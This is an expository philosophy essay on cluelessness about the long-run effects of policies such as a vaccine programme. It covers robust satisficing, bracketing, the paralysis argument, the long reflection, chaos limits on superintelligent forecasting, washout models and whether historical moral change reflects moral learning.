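Weighing theories doesn't remove cluelessness about outcomes, since a minister who knew that B was true would still need probabilities for what her policies will do. Flood and water-supply planners often don't have these probabilities, and some have stopped trying to maximise expected value. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend robust satisficing instead. The planner decides what result would be good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

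Suppose a coastal city can build a low sea wall or an expensive high one, and nobody knows how likely each amount of sea-level rise is. The scores below are net benefits, and the city considers 50 good enough.

| Sea-level rise | Low wall | High wall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 90 | 40 |
| Moderate | 70 | 60 |
| Large | −50 | 70 |
| Extreme | −200 | 55 |

The low wall is good enough in two futures and the high wall in three, so the city builds the high wall. In practice, planners repeat the analysis several times. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes how they can use the first results to think of new wall designs, revise the list of futures and run the comparison again.

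*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines this approach in planning tools that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research institute. One of the two challenges it discusses is that the method may implicitly rely on the probabilities it is meant to do without. If the city's analysts split the small rise into three futures, of 10, 20 and 30 centimetres, and the scores stay the same, the low wall is good enough in four futures and the high wall still in only three. To call this count unfair, the analysts need some idea of how likely each future is.

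The other challenge is to explain why the city should aim for an option that is merely good enough. If the threshold is 65 instead of 50, the low wall passes in two futures and the high wall in one. The city could drop the threshold and compare how far each wall might fall short of the better choice. The worst shortfall is 50 for the high wall and 255 for the low one, so the high wall also does better on this test. By using it, the city would be seeking the best option by a cautious standard instead of settling for an acceptable one.

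Robust satisficing seems most useful when planners can list the main possibilities, as they roughly can for a sea wall that will last a century. Over a thousand years, the list would leave out most of what matters. The method also needs plans that do well in many futures. If the vaccines' long-run effects are as uncertain as in the worked example, paying for them turns out badly in about as many futures as refusing does.

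### Setting aside the effects nobody can judge

Most people who give to a malaria charity don't think about how their donation will affect the population in the year 3000, and they don't feel they have to. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to turn this attitude into a precise theory. They propose that people should set aside, or bracket, the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest.

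The main example used to explain bracketing compares a charity that provides malaria nets with one that grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth 50, or −100 if humanity uses up its resources. With the wish, the chance of humanity using them up is 30%, so the expected value is 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. With the nets, the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, because nobody knows what a larger population will do, so the expected value is between −60 and 15. An ordinary consequentialist with imprecise probabilities can't say which charity is better. Bracketing leaves out the future, where the uncertainty lies, and favors the nets because 10 is more than 1.

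By the same reasoning, the ministers should fund the vaccines, since what remains after bracketing is 1,000 lives saved. The reasoning also implies that a programme that kills 1,000 children is wrong, which the calculation with the full range of probabilities couldn't show.

The simplest version of the theory compares the options for each affected person separately and drops everyone for whom the comparison is unclear. Kollin and colleagues call this bottom-up bracketing and show that it can go badly wrong. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 and also gives 10 to either Ben or Cara, depending on an event nobody can predict. The other gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara would get nothing from the first. Nobody can say which option is better for Ben or for Cara, so bottom-up bracketing drops them both and picks the first option because it is better for Ann. But the second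 option always produces a total of 20, while the first produces only 11.

They therefore prefer a top-down version, which uses the largest groups for whom the comparison is clear. Ann, Ben and Cara together form such a group, so this version picks the second option. Impartial Partially (2026) has since revived the person-by-person approach in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*.

The main objection is that both versions can go round in circles. Suppose nobody has any idea whether it will rain, and three plans would affect two people as follows:

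| Plan | Ann | Ben if it rains | Ben if it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether plan 1 or plan 2 is better for Ben, so the choice depends on Ann's interests, which favor plan 1. Plan 2 beats plan 3 for the same reason. But plan 3 is better for Ben than plan 1 in either kind of weather, and he gains more than Ann loses, so plan 3 beats plan 1.

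Someone could exploit this. Suppose an official has plan 1 and can either pay a small fee to keep it for good or be offered plan 2 and then plan 3. She works backwards. If she still had plan 1 at the last offer, she would swap it for plan 3, so refusing plan 2 would leave her with plan 3. She prefers plan 2 to plan 3, so she would accept plan 2. Since she ranks plan 1 above plan 2 even after the fee, she pays, though she could have kept plan 1 for free by refusing both offers.

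Kollin and colleagues reply that, before any bracketing, she should rule out any course of action that is worse than another available one by ordinary consequentialist standards. This rules out paying the fee, which is worse than ending up with plan 3 whatever the weather. It also rules out keeping plan 1 to the end. She then uses bracketing to choose between the courses that lead to plans 2 and 3, and ends up with plan 2. This stops the trick, but it means she sometimes has to act against the ranking that bracketing gives when two plans are compared directly. Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that theirs is the best way to extend the theory. They suspect it may fail to recommend gathering information about people whose interests she has set aside.

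Bracketing also requires deciding what to bracket. Comparing the options person by person is awkward because which people exist depends on what the government does, so Kollin and colleagues suggest using small regions of space and time instead. The size of the regions matters a lot, because if one region contained the vaccinated villages for the next thousand years, the comparison for that region would be unclear, and the saved children would be set aside along with their descendants.

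If bracketing is right, people should usually concentrate on helping those alive now or soon. Greaves and MacAskill think some long-term projects would still be justified, because they doubt that any reasonable range of probabilities makes efforts to prevent human extinction look useless. Kollin and colleagues think Greaves and MacAskill underestimate how easily such efforts can backfire.

*Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni, 2025) extends the idea to moral theories. If consequentialism gives a minister no verdict on the vaccines, she can act on the other theories she takes seriously, such as one on which governments owe their children protection. Without a step like this, one theory that gives no verdict can leave the expected score indeterminate, because a range from −19,000 to 21,000 still includes zero after she multiplies it by 40%.

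None of this has settled the matter. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that an essay competition on cluelessness drew 76 entries in August 2026. The judges, two of whom co-wrote the bracketing paper, awarded several prizes but withheld the special prize of up to $50,000.

### Whether duties escape the problem

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, claim that the difficulty of predicting consequences is a worse problem for people who think morality is mainly about duties, even though a duty not to kill doesn't seem to require a forecast. Their argument uses two common beliefs, that doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm to happen, and that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Together these explain why a driver hurrying to rescue five people from the tide mustn't run over someone who is blocking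 the road.

Now suppose the same driver goes out to buy milk. She slightly delays other people, which changes who is born, and some of the people born as a result will cause fatal accidents while others will prevent them. Say that over the centuries her trip leads to 500 deaths and prevents 500 others. If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, the 500 deaths she prevents make up for only 250 of those she causes, and the only other benefit to weigh against the remaining 250 is the milk. If she had stayed at home, other people would have died in accidents, but she would only have allowed those deaths. So it seems she should stay at home and do as little as possible for the rest of her life.

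MacAskill and Mogensen don't believe this conclusion. They offer it as a reason to doubt the beliefs that lead to it, and they go through the obvious ways out:

- The driver can't foresee these deaths, so perhaps they don't count. But if this means ignoring any risk below a fixed probability, then someone who may ignore a tiny chance of killing one person may also ignore the same chance of killing a million.
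- The deaths come about through other people's free choices. So do the deaths that result from selling weapons to a brutal dictator, and that doesn't excuse the arms trader.
- The chain of causes is too long and tangled. But imagine a button on top of a sealed machine with millions of unknown parts. If someone knows that pressing it will kill a man in the front row, the complexity of the machine is no defence.

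A more promising reply is that the trip doesn't make anyone's prospects worse, because for any particular person it is as likely to prevent an accident as to cause one. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. They think it would be wrong for a town to use this ambulance, even though everyone there might be safer with it.

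Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends a version of the reply anyway. On the view she explores, doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance, so the trip to buy milk is fine. The ambulance is a difficult case for this view, but vaccination supports it. A vaccine may seriously injure a very small number of children even though it lowers every child's risk of harm in advance, and few people think doctors violate a duty not to harm by giving it.

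Richard Chappell discusses another possible solution in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), which he credits to David O'Brien. If the strict duty covers only harms that people intend, or use as a means to something else, then the driver hasn't violated it, because she set out to buy milk and didn't intend any accidents. But the man blocking the road to the beach isn't a means to anything either, and most believers in duties want to call running him over wrong. Chappell suspects that people's intuitions here mostly depend on how vivid the victim is, which would make the stricter duty hard to defend.

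A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, questions the arithmetic because a typical life may contain far more benefit than harm. If the people who exist because of the trip do ten good things for every equally large harm, the trip is wrong only if harm counts more than ten times as much as benefit. The post also points out that the argument would forbid having children, which most people who believe in such duties have considered and think permissible.

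MacAskill and Mogensen's solution to their own argument is to work for the distant future. The argument depends on the driver's aim being small compared with the effects she can't foresee. If she is trying to prevent human extinction, her aim is as large as those effects. But this solution permits only acts of that kind, so "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". The objection in the forum post is that preventing extinction would lead to vastly more people and so to vastly more harm, which by the original reasoning makes it even worse than buying milk. Complex cluelessness is also a problem, because the driver would have to know which acts improve the distant future.

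So a believer in duties has to account for distant effects. Unruh's answer seems the most natural. It makes the duty depend on the risks a person can foresee, which is roughly how Jill's duty to her patient works.

### Postponing what nobody can undo

A person who doesn't know what is right can also try to avoid choices that would stop others from correcting a mistake later. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes this for humanity as a whole. People would first reduce the risk of extinction and similar disasters to a low level and keep it there. They would then spend a long time working out what future they want, a stage Ord calls the long reflection. They would wait until after this stage to take bold steps that might be impossible to reverse, such as genetically improving human biology.

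Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes figures from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to William MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Felix Stocker) cites a description that mentions tens of thousands of years, perhaps aided by improved mental abilities.

Some invented numbers illustrate the case for waiting. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of choosing well if it acts now, and a good choice is worth 100 and a bad one nothing. Acting now is worth 60. If reflection would raise the chance to 90%, waiting is worth 90, minus any losses from the delay. But if waiting could also ruin the future, the chance of that must be below one in three for waiting to be better. The case for waiting also depends on reflection leading people towards better answers, which in turn depends on whether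 careful reasoners would converge.

Robin Hanson, an economist, thinks the danger is large. He points out that small choices by many people add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control over people's lives than preventing a nuclear war does, and Hanson thinks that much control would amount to a world government. Ord hopes a bare minimum of binding international rules will be enough. Such rules might stop one country from endangering everyone, but they seem unlikely to hold back ordinary social and technological change.

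Hanson also worries that the wait would never end. People who had grown up in an unchanging world of debate might come to think it ideal, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision forever. Stocker similarly asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. He adds that nobody could expect to solve moral philosophy in isolation. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* warns that limits on physical progress could damage people's ability to reason and improve morally, so the delay might undermine its own purpose.

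*Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, a reply to Hanson, attributes the dispute to a difference in values. Hanson doesn't mind a future that contains little of what people now care about, so he has less reason to accept a delay meant to protect those things. That may explain some of his hostility, but people who want to protect present values should worry just as much about a permanent world government.

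A more modest version would delay only a few irreversible decisions, such as settling other star systems. But "irreversible" needs a careful definition, because if Greaves is right that small delays change who is born, helping an old lady across the road is irreversible too. And some decisions can't wait, because the children who need vaccines this year will be too old for them, or dead, before the reflection has properly begun.

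## How far ahead a superintelligence could predict

If a superintelligence could tell the ministers what the vaccines will lead to, they would have less need to bracket distant effects or to wait. Physics partly determines whether it could. A better reasoner can learn more from the same measurements, but in some systems even a tiny measurement error eventually ruins the forecast.

### What better measurement buys

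A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and new instruments measure the atmosphere a million times more precisely. A million is about 2^20, so the smaller error takes about 20 doublings, or 40 days, to grow as large as the old one was at the start. The new instruments therefore extend the forecast by about 40 days. Making them another million times more precise adds only another 40 days, and extending the original forecast by a year would take measurements about 10^55 times more precise.

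The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may be even less predictable than this. Errors about small things, such as a single cloud, grow faster than errors about a storm 1,000 kilometres wide, and they spread to larger and larger scales. Measuring ever smaller things then extends the forecast by less and less. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds four days to the forecast, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain would stay below eight days however many improvements followed.

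Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting particular weather at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. The paper adds that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged. More recent simulations suggest a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

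Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each one with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, fitting the forecasts to two days of weather at first and eventually to 14. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average, and even the least improved had 77% less. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts were useful for about 27 days and still measurably better than the unadjusted ones after 33.

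However, the researchers could find these starting conditions only because they already knew the weather that followed. When they added the average adjustment to every forecast, the error fell by only 1–2%. The adjustments also partly made up for GraphCast's own faults. In forecasts four days ahead, the same starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error by 62%, but reduced the error of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%.

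Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors about small features may affect large weather systems less than people thought. That may be right, but the version of GraphCast they used divides the globe into cells about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, so it can't represent the small features that worried Lorenz. The experiment makes the two-week limit less certain, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict the weather further ahead than that.

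Greaves's argument about who gets born would hold even if storms could be forecast several months ahead, because storms delay people and so can change which children are conceived. A superintelligence that couldn't forecast the storms of the year after next couldn't predict who will be conceived then, let alone identify a great-grandchild who will start a war.

### Particular events and averages

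In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos would limit the predictions of even a reasoner with as much intelligence, memory and computing power as the laws of physics allow. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can measure the world, and chaos can turn uncertainty about atoms into uncertainty about things people care about. Nobody could therefore make the measurements needed by the mind that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knew the position of everything in nature and all the forces acting on it, and could calculate the whole future.

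A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), illustrates this with three games. Almost anyone can play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess, the best machines have beaten the best people since 1997. In pinball, neither a person nor a machine can plan beyond a few bounces. If uncertainty about the ball's position grows fivefold at each bounce, an error the width of an atom grows to more than two centimetres after 12 bounces.

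Chaos may also make people hard to predict. Networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically, with errors growing substantially in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of a brain might soon stop matching the original. Heninger and Johnson say it is an open question how much this affects what people do.

But averages can stay predictable long after particular events no longer are. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on 1 July 2126, but July that year will almost certainly be warmer than January. The government's question about the vaccines is more like comparing the two months than forecasting rain on one day. In the worked example, the government needs to know whether *p*, the probability that the long-run effect is good, is above 0.4995. A superintelligence could know this without knowing who will be alive in 2500.

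Heninger and Johnson accept that averages are sometimes predictable, but describe two kinds of chaos in which they aren't. The averages may drift unpredictably, or the system may settle into one of several patterns depending on how it starts. A region might end up with small families and good schools, or with large families and poor schools, because of unforeseeable events. A superintelligence would then need to know how likely each pattern is and how the vaccines change those odds.

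Nobody has shown whether populations behave like this over centuries. So chaos is a strong reason to think that no one can know which act is objectively best, but a much weaker reason to think that no one can compare acts by their expected value.

Critics also reply that the argument from chaos seems to rule out human planning too, since planning requires prediction and much of the world is chaotic. Yet people have planned and made trips to the Moon. To show that a superintelligence would predict little better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities in the world.

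### Steering without predicting

An expert pinball player doesn't need to know where the ball will be in 20 bounces, only how to keep it where the flippers can control it. A reader makes this point in a comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong. Similarly, engineers can hold a double pendulum upright by shaking it very fast, although its free motion is chaotic. Chaos can even make steering easier, because a small push at the right moment can have a large effect.

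But AI Impacts points out that anyone steering the weather would have to adjust their efforts every day as new errors grew. Another LessWrong reader adds that less clever agents can cancel a cleverer agent's push if they watch the system more closely. They can also make themselves hard to predict by basing their decisions on random numbers.

Steering does help with the vaccines. The government could ask whether later people will be able to correct the programme's bad effects, instead of forecasting them for a thousand years. If the region is crowded in 2100, for example, the government then can build more houses. If later governments removed 2% of the remaining harm every year, 13% would be left after a century and about two billionths after 1,000 years.

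This relies on many successive governments noticing the harm, agreeing that it is harm and wanting to remove it. A superintelligence could instead stay in charge and remove the harm itself. It could then predict a great deal, because it would be deciding what happened. But whether anyone may control people for a thousand years is also a moral question. The superintelligence would also have to know which outcome to aim for. It might be able to bring about either the larger total welfare or the higher average welfare, but being able to do so wouldn't give it a reason to prefer one.

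Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* imagines an ordinary person with nearly perfect foresight, who knows how likely every possible result of every possible act is, but not how each chance event will turn out. Tarsney thinks this person could write a book of instructions for putting civilisation on a better path, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade powerful people to follow the instructions.

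Tarsney concludes that if nobody today can improve the distant future, the reason is ignorance, not lack of power. This is encouraging for people who expect a lot from a superintelligence. But to improve the distant future, a superintelligence would have to measure and compute each action's chances of doing so, and chaos limits how accurate it could be.

### Forecasts that have come due

Old forecasts help show how predictable politics is, which chaos theory doesn't do. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. The forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion, and the probability that national borders would change. Tetlock and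 colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance.

Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than non-specialists, but were no better at predicting border changes. On subjects where expertise hadn't helped with shorter-range forecasts, accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead. This suggests that knowledge can help people predict further ahead in some areas but barely help in others, and a superintelligence's advantage might be just as uneven.

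The evidence is weak, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. They had few forecasters, a crude test of who counted as an expert and a flawed probability scale, and the forecasters had little time to think. The forecasts could also be checked against only one course of history. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

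Some forecasting mistakes are mistakes in reasoning, which a superintelligence wouldn't make. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. But a superintelligence couldn't work out from arithmetic alone whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.1%, and at 0.1% the risk over a century is less than 10%.

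Hardly any evidence exists about longer periods. In 1997 some of the forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war over the next 100 years, and nobody can finish scoring those answers until 2097. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead that could be used to judge accuracy. Contests between AI systems and human forecasters don't provide this evidence, because most of their questions resolve within weeks or months. An AI system released in 2026 can't have a 25-year record before 2051, however well it does on such questions.

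### How long a difference lasts

A superintelligence might not need to predict very far ahead if most acts eventually stop making a difference. Tarsney models this possibility, comparing $1 million spent on public health, which he assumes produces 10,000 years of healthy life, with the same amount spent on reducing the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation.

The benefit of preventing the catastrophe lasts only until something cancels it. A later war might destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or, if civilisation had been lost, another intelligent species might have taken its place, and from then on saving it would make no difference. If such events happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the probability that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). At a rate of 0.1% per year, the benefit has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

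| Yearly chance of being cancelled | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts 1 million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | practically 0% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

Tarsney starts the clock 1,000 years from now, and he deliberately makes cautious assumptions about the rest. He supposes that $1 million raises the chance of civilisation surviving until then by only 2 in 100 trillion, and that a surviving civilisation on Earth is worth 6 billion years of healthy life per year. On average the difference lasts 1/*r* years, so if people never leave Earth, the expected benefit is roughly

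(2 × 10^−14) × (6 × 10^9) ÷ *r* = 0.00012 ÷ *r* years of healthy life.

This is more than 10,000 only if *r* is below about 0.0000012% per year, which requires an extraordinarily stable world. If people settle other stars, the benefit grows over time, and preventing the catastrophe is better if *r* is below about 0.0135%. The result depends just as much on the other assumptions. If the money raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion and the future Earth is worth 100 times as much per year, the threshold rises to 0.6% in the case where people stay on Earth.

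Nobody knows the true value of *r*, and this uncertainty makes long-lasting effects more likely than the average rate would imply. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.0001% a year. The probability that a difference lasts 10,000 years is then about half of 99%, or 50%, whereas using the average rate of about 0.05% would give less than 1%. After a long time, nearly all the remaining expected benefit comes from the possibility that *r* is low and the world is stable.

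Tarsney concludes that people who maximise expected value should probably still care about the distant future, though perhaps on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions. He worries that this conclusion may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which is again the problem of fanaticism. Because he also assumes that only total welfare matters and that people have precise probabilities, his model doesn't resolve the government's worry that it can't tell whether the vaccines' long-run effects are good or bad.

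It does show that the worry would stop mattering if the programme's effect on population size were likely to end soon enough. Suppose the effect does good or harm equal to 1,000 lives a year for as long as it lasts. If it has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, it lasts 1,000 years on average and amounts to 1,000,000 lives, as in the worked example. If the chance is 5%, it lasts 20 years on average and amounts to 20,000 lives. With *p* still between 0.49 and 0.51, the programme's expected value is then between 600 and 1,400 lives, so the government should pay. In this example, paying is better for every *p* in that range as long as the yearly chance of ending is above 2%.

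Effects can fade in this sense even if they permanently change which people are born. The vaccines might lead to an entirely different set of people being alive in the year 3000, without giving anyone a reason to expect those people to be better or worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived.

### A billion years

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that some futures are too distant to influence any decision. According to his washout argument, nobody can justifiably believe that anything they do now will have more than a negligible good effect a billion or more years from now.

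Part of the argument is about cluelessness. Schwitzgebel tells deliberately outrageous stories to show how easy it is to make a case for almost anything. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, but would frighten any survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. The war would raise humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%. He thinks we have no good way to tell whether stories like this are worse than the ones people tell in favour of preventing extinction.

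Schwitzgebel also argues that even if we could guess which acts would help, the expected effect would be negligible. For an act to make a difference in a billion years, an unbroken chain of events has to connect the two. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, its chance of lasting is less than one in 10^3,000,000. He then assumes, much more generously, that after the first 10,000 years the chance of a break is only 1% per million years. Even so, the chain has only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years, not counting the risk that it breaks in the first 10,000.

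Tarsney's model uses the same kind of compounding, so the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Schwitzgebel is concerned with what happens after the first billion years. In Tarsney's model with space settlement, if *r* is 0.001% per year, nearly all the benefit of preventing the catastrophe comes within the first two million years. Schwitzgebel accepts that people should make humble guesses about the next thousand years, and thinks many projects that people support for the sake of the distant future are worthwhile on that basis.

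The weak point in his second argument is that he considers each possible rate separately. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the true rate is one in a billion per year. A difference would then have at least a 0.37% chance of lasting a billion years, even if it were certain to disappear before then at every other rate. He could reply that 1% is far too high, since no human institution has lasted even a hundred-thousandth of that time. But to get back to a figure like one in 10^3,000,000, he would have to be almost perfectly certain that the future is unstable, and it is hard to see what could justify that. His argument about cluelessness is harder to answer, because a more stable world would preserve harm as well as good.

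### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test the weather limit by looking for better starting conditions without using later weather, then trying them in physics-based models. If this produced useful forecasts a month ahead, small errors would matter less than Lorenz thought. If the improvement disappeared, GraphCast's success would probably have come from hindsight and from correcting its own faults.

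For the vaccines, knowing how long social differences last would be more useful. Historians could look for similar districts where vaccination arrived decades apart by accident, and measure how quickly their populations became alike again. A gap that shrank by 5% a year would support ignoring the very distant effects. Slower fading would be much harder to measure, because a gap that shrank by 0.1% a year would still be 82% of its original size after two centuries and might look permanent in noisy records.

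Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that the ideal experiment for testing long-range foresight would collect many forecasts made by different methods, but each study would take at least ten years to give results. Researchers might save time by training AI systems only on texts written before 1900 and asking them about the 20th century. They would have to keep out all later knowledge, including any hints in the designers' choice of questions.

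Such a test could separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of evidence, because every system would learn from the same texts. If forecasts stayed accurate further into the century as systems became more capable, that would suggest a superintelligence might predict further still. If all the systems failed at about the same date, better reasoning alone probably wouldn't give the ministers their answer.

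## Whether moral change over history is learning

In 1800 slavery was legal in much of the world, and today it is illegal in every country. If people gave it up because they found out that it was wrong, then moral knowledge grows, and a superintelligence might make it grow much faster. But moral opinion may just drift, as fashions and accents do, and then a superintelligence would have no process of discovery to speed up.

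### What counts as progress

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks moral progress in belief means a deeper grasp of concepts people already have. Parents who have always condemned cruelty, for example, may realize that beating a child for bad schoolwork is cruel. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell put more weight on practices and institutions, which can improve before anyone's beliefs do. A factory owner may stop employing children only because he fears a fine. Moral realists can add that people make progress when their beliefs describe the moral facts more accurately.

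These accounts describe abolition differently. According to Moody-Adams, people who already valued liberty came to understand that it also mattered for the people they had enslaved. According to Buchanan and Powell, laws and institutions improved. According to a realist, people came to believe something true. Only the realist's account requires moral facts that are true whatever anyone thinks, so a person can believe in moral progress and reject realism. The book *Moral Teleology* takes this position, explaining moral progress through cultural evolution.

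On any of these accounts, someone has to judge which changes are improvements, and people naturally use their current standards. Albert Musschenga and Gerben Meynen point out that most Dutch people today would say their country has made moral progress since the 16th century, but the Dutch of the 16th century might well disagree. A strict Calvinist of 1580, for example, would object that the country no longer punishes blasphemy.

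Judging the past by today's views can make even random change look like progress. Suppose a society has yes-or-no views on many moral questions, and each view has a 10% chance of flipping at random every century. On average, the share of views from *n* centuries ago that match today's is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.8^*n*.

| Centuries ago | Views that match today's |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 55% |
| 5 | 66% |
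| 2 | 82% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0 | 100% |

People in this society would see steady moral improvement over the previous thousand years. A thousand years later, their descendants would also see steady improvement, but they would be judging by different standards.

Scientists also judge old theories by present ones, but they have checks that people in the past would have accepted. A medieval doctor who blamed illness on an imbalance of bile, blood and phlegm still wanted his patients to live, and could have counted how many did. Some moral changes pass a similar test, since people in the past didn't want to be tortured or enslaved themselves. It is harder to think of a test that would have persuaded an early Calvinist to tolerate blasphemy.

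### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

Michael Huemer thinks the actual history is too orderly to be drift. Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) argues that the world has become more liberal because liberalism is correct. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects each person's dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. Some of his evidence, apart from slavery:

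- Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today.
- Medieval governments executed people for offences such as stealing cabbages, and tortured suspected witches until they named others. Most of the world has since abolished torture.
- No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now.
- Earlier peoples honoured conquerors such as Alexander the Great. The British gave up their empire in the 20th century, and Huemer thinks they did so because they had a conscience, not because they lacked the power to keep it. (That is debatable, since the Second World War had left Britain close to bankruptcy.)

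Huemer points out that moral changes over history fit one coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every country. Random change would move views on some issues one way and views on others the opposite way, and it would often reverse itself. Huemer compares the actual pattern to how astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela came to agree about the age of the Earth.

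According to Huemer, most people take their moral views from their culture, but a few are slightly less biased than the rest. John Locke argued for religious toleration in the 17th century but refused to extend it to atheists, because he thought they had no reason to keep their oaths. Once people were used to tolerating other churches, later reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too. Huemer thinks reformers usually win because they reason better than their opponents and tend to have influential jobs.

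This lets him say that slavery ended because it was unjust, without treating injustice as a force that acts on people. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and slavery is unjust, people will probably come to see that it is. People also tend to abolish what they see as unjust.

Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberal values. But someone with liberal values who lists the great moral changes of history will naturally pick liberal ones. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that this selection and a Western point of view account for part of the trend, but thinks enough of it is real to need explaining.

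### Interest, sympathy and wealth

Hopster's own explanation does not rely on moral facts. Huemer treats it as a remarkable coincidence that attitudes to slavery, war, women and democracy all changed in the same direction, but these changes influenced one another. For instance, movements for racial and sexual equality in the United States both appealed to rights. Countries also influenced one another when they negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations and adopted it in 1948, with a world war still fresh in people's memories. Their agreement was therefore not independent, unlike that of astronomers who measure the same star separately and get the same result.

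Hopster adds that similar economies create similar problems of cooperation, and that people dislike inconsistency. Once a society gives rights to some of its members, the others can ask what makes them different. He admits that a society could also become consistent by taking rights away, so the dislike of inconsistency explains why arguments change minds but not why the changes were liberal. He explains their liberal direction partly by shared experience, such as Europe's memory of Nazi rule.

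Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, gives self-interest a larger role. Most people dislike being bullied and push back when they can. Anthropologists report that nomadic foragers share the meat from large animals and don't let one man give orders to another. If early humans lived like this, equality within the group is very old, farming largely destroyed it, and modern liberalism is partly a return to it. As more groups win protection, life becomes more peaceful, and Cofnas thinks people who live in peace become more sensitive to violence and more willing to sympathise with strangers.

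This explains why people so often discover their own rights first. The American colonists declared that all men are created equal while many of them owned slaves. If they had simply perceived a general truth about equality, it is odd that they didn't apply it to the people they enslaved. Huemer can answer that they were halfway reformers, like Locke. Both explanations fit the case, but Cofnas's gives a reason why the colonists stopped where they did.

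Self-interest can't explain why people have come to care about animals, since animals can't organise to demand better treatment. Cofnas would have to explain this by sympathy, and a realist can say that sympathy is how we notice that suffering matters. Cofnas replies by applying Street's Darwinian dilemma to sympathy. He claims only to have shown that convergence by itself supports neither side, not to have refuted realism. That is enough to damage Huemer's argument, which depends on realism explaining convergence better. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly argues that realists need separate evidence that people came to agree for the right reasons.

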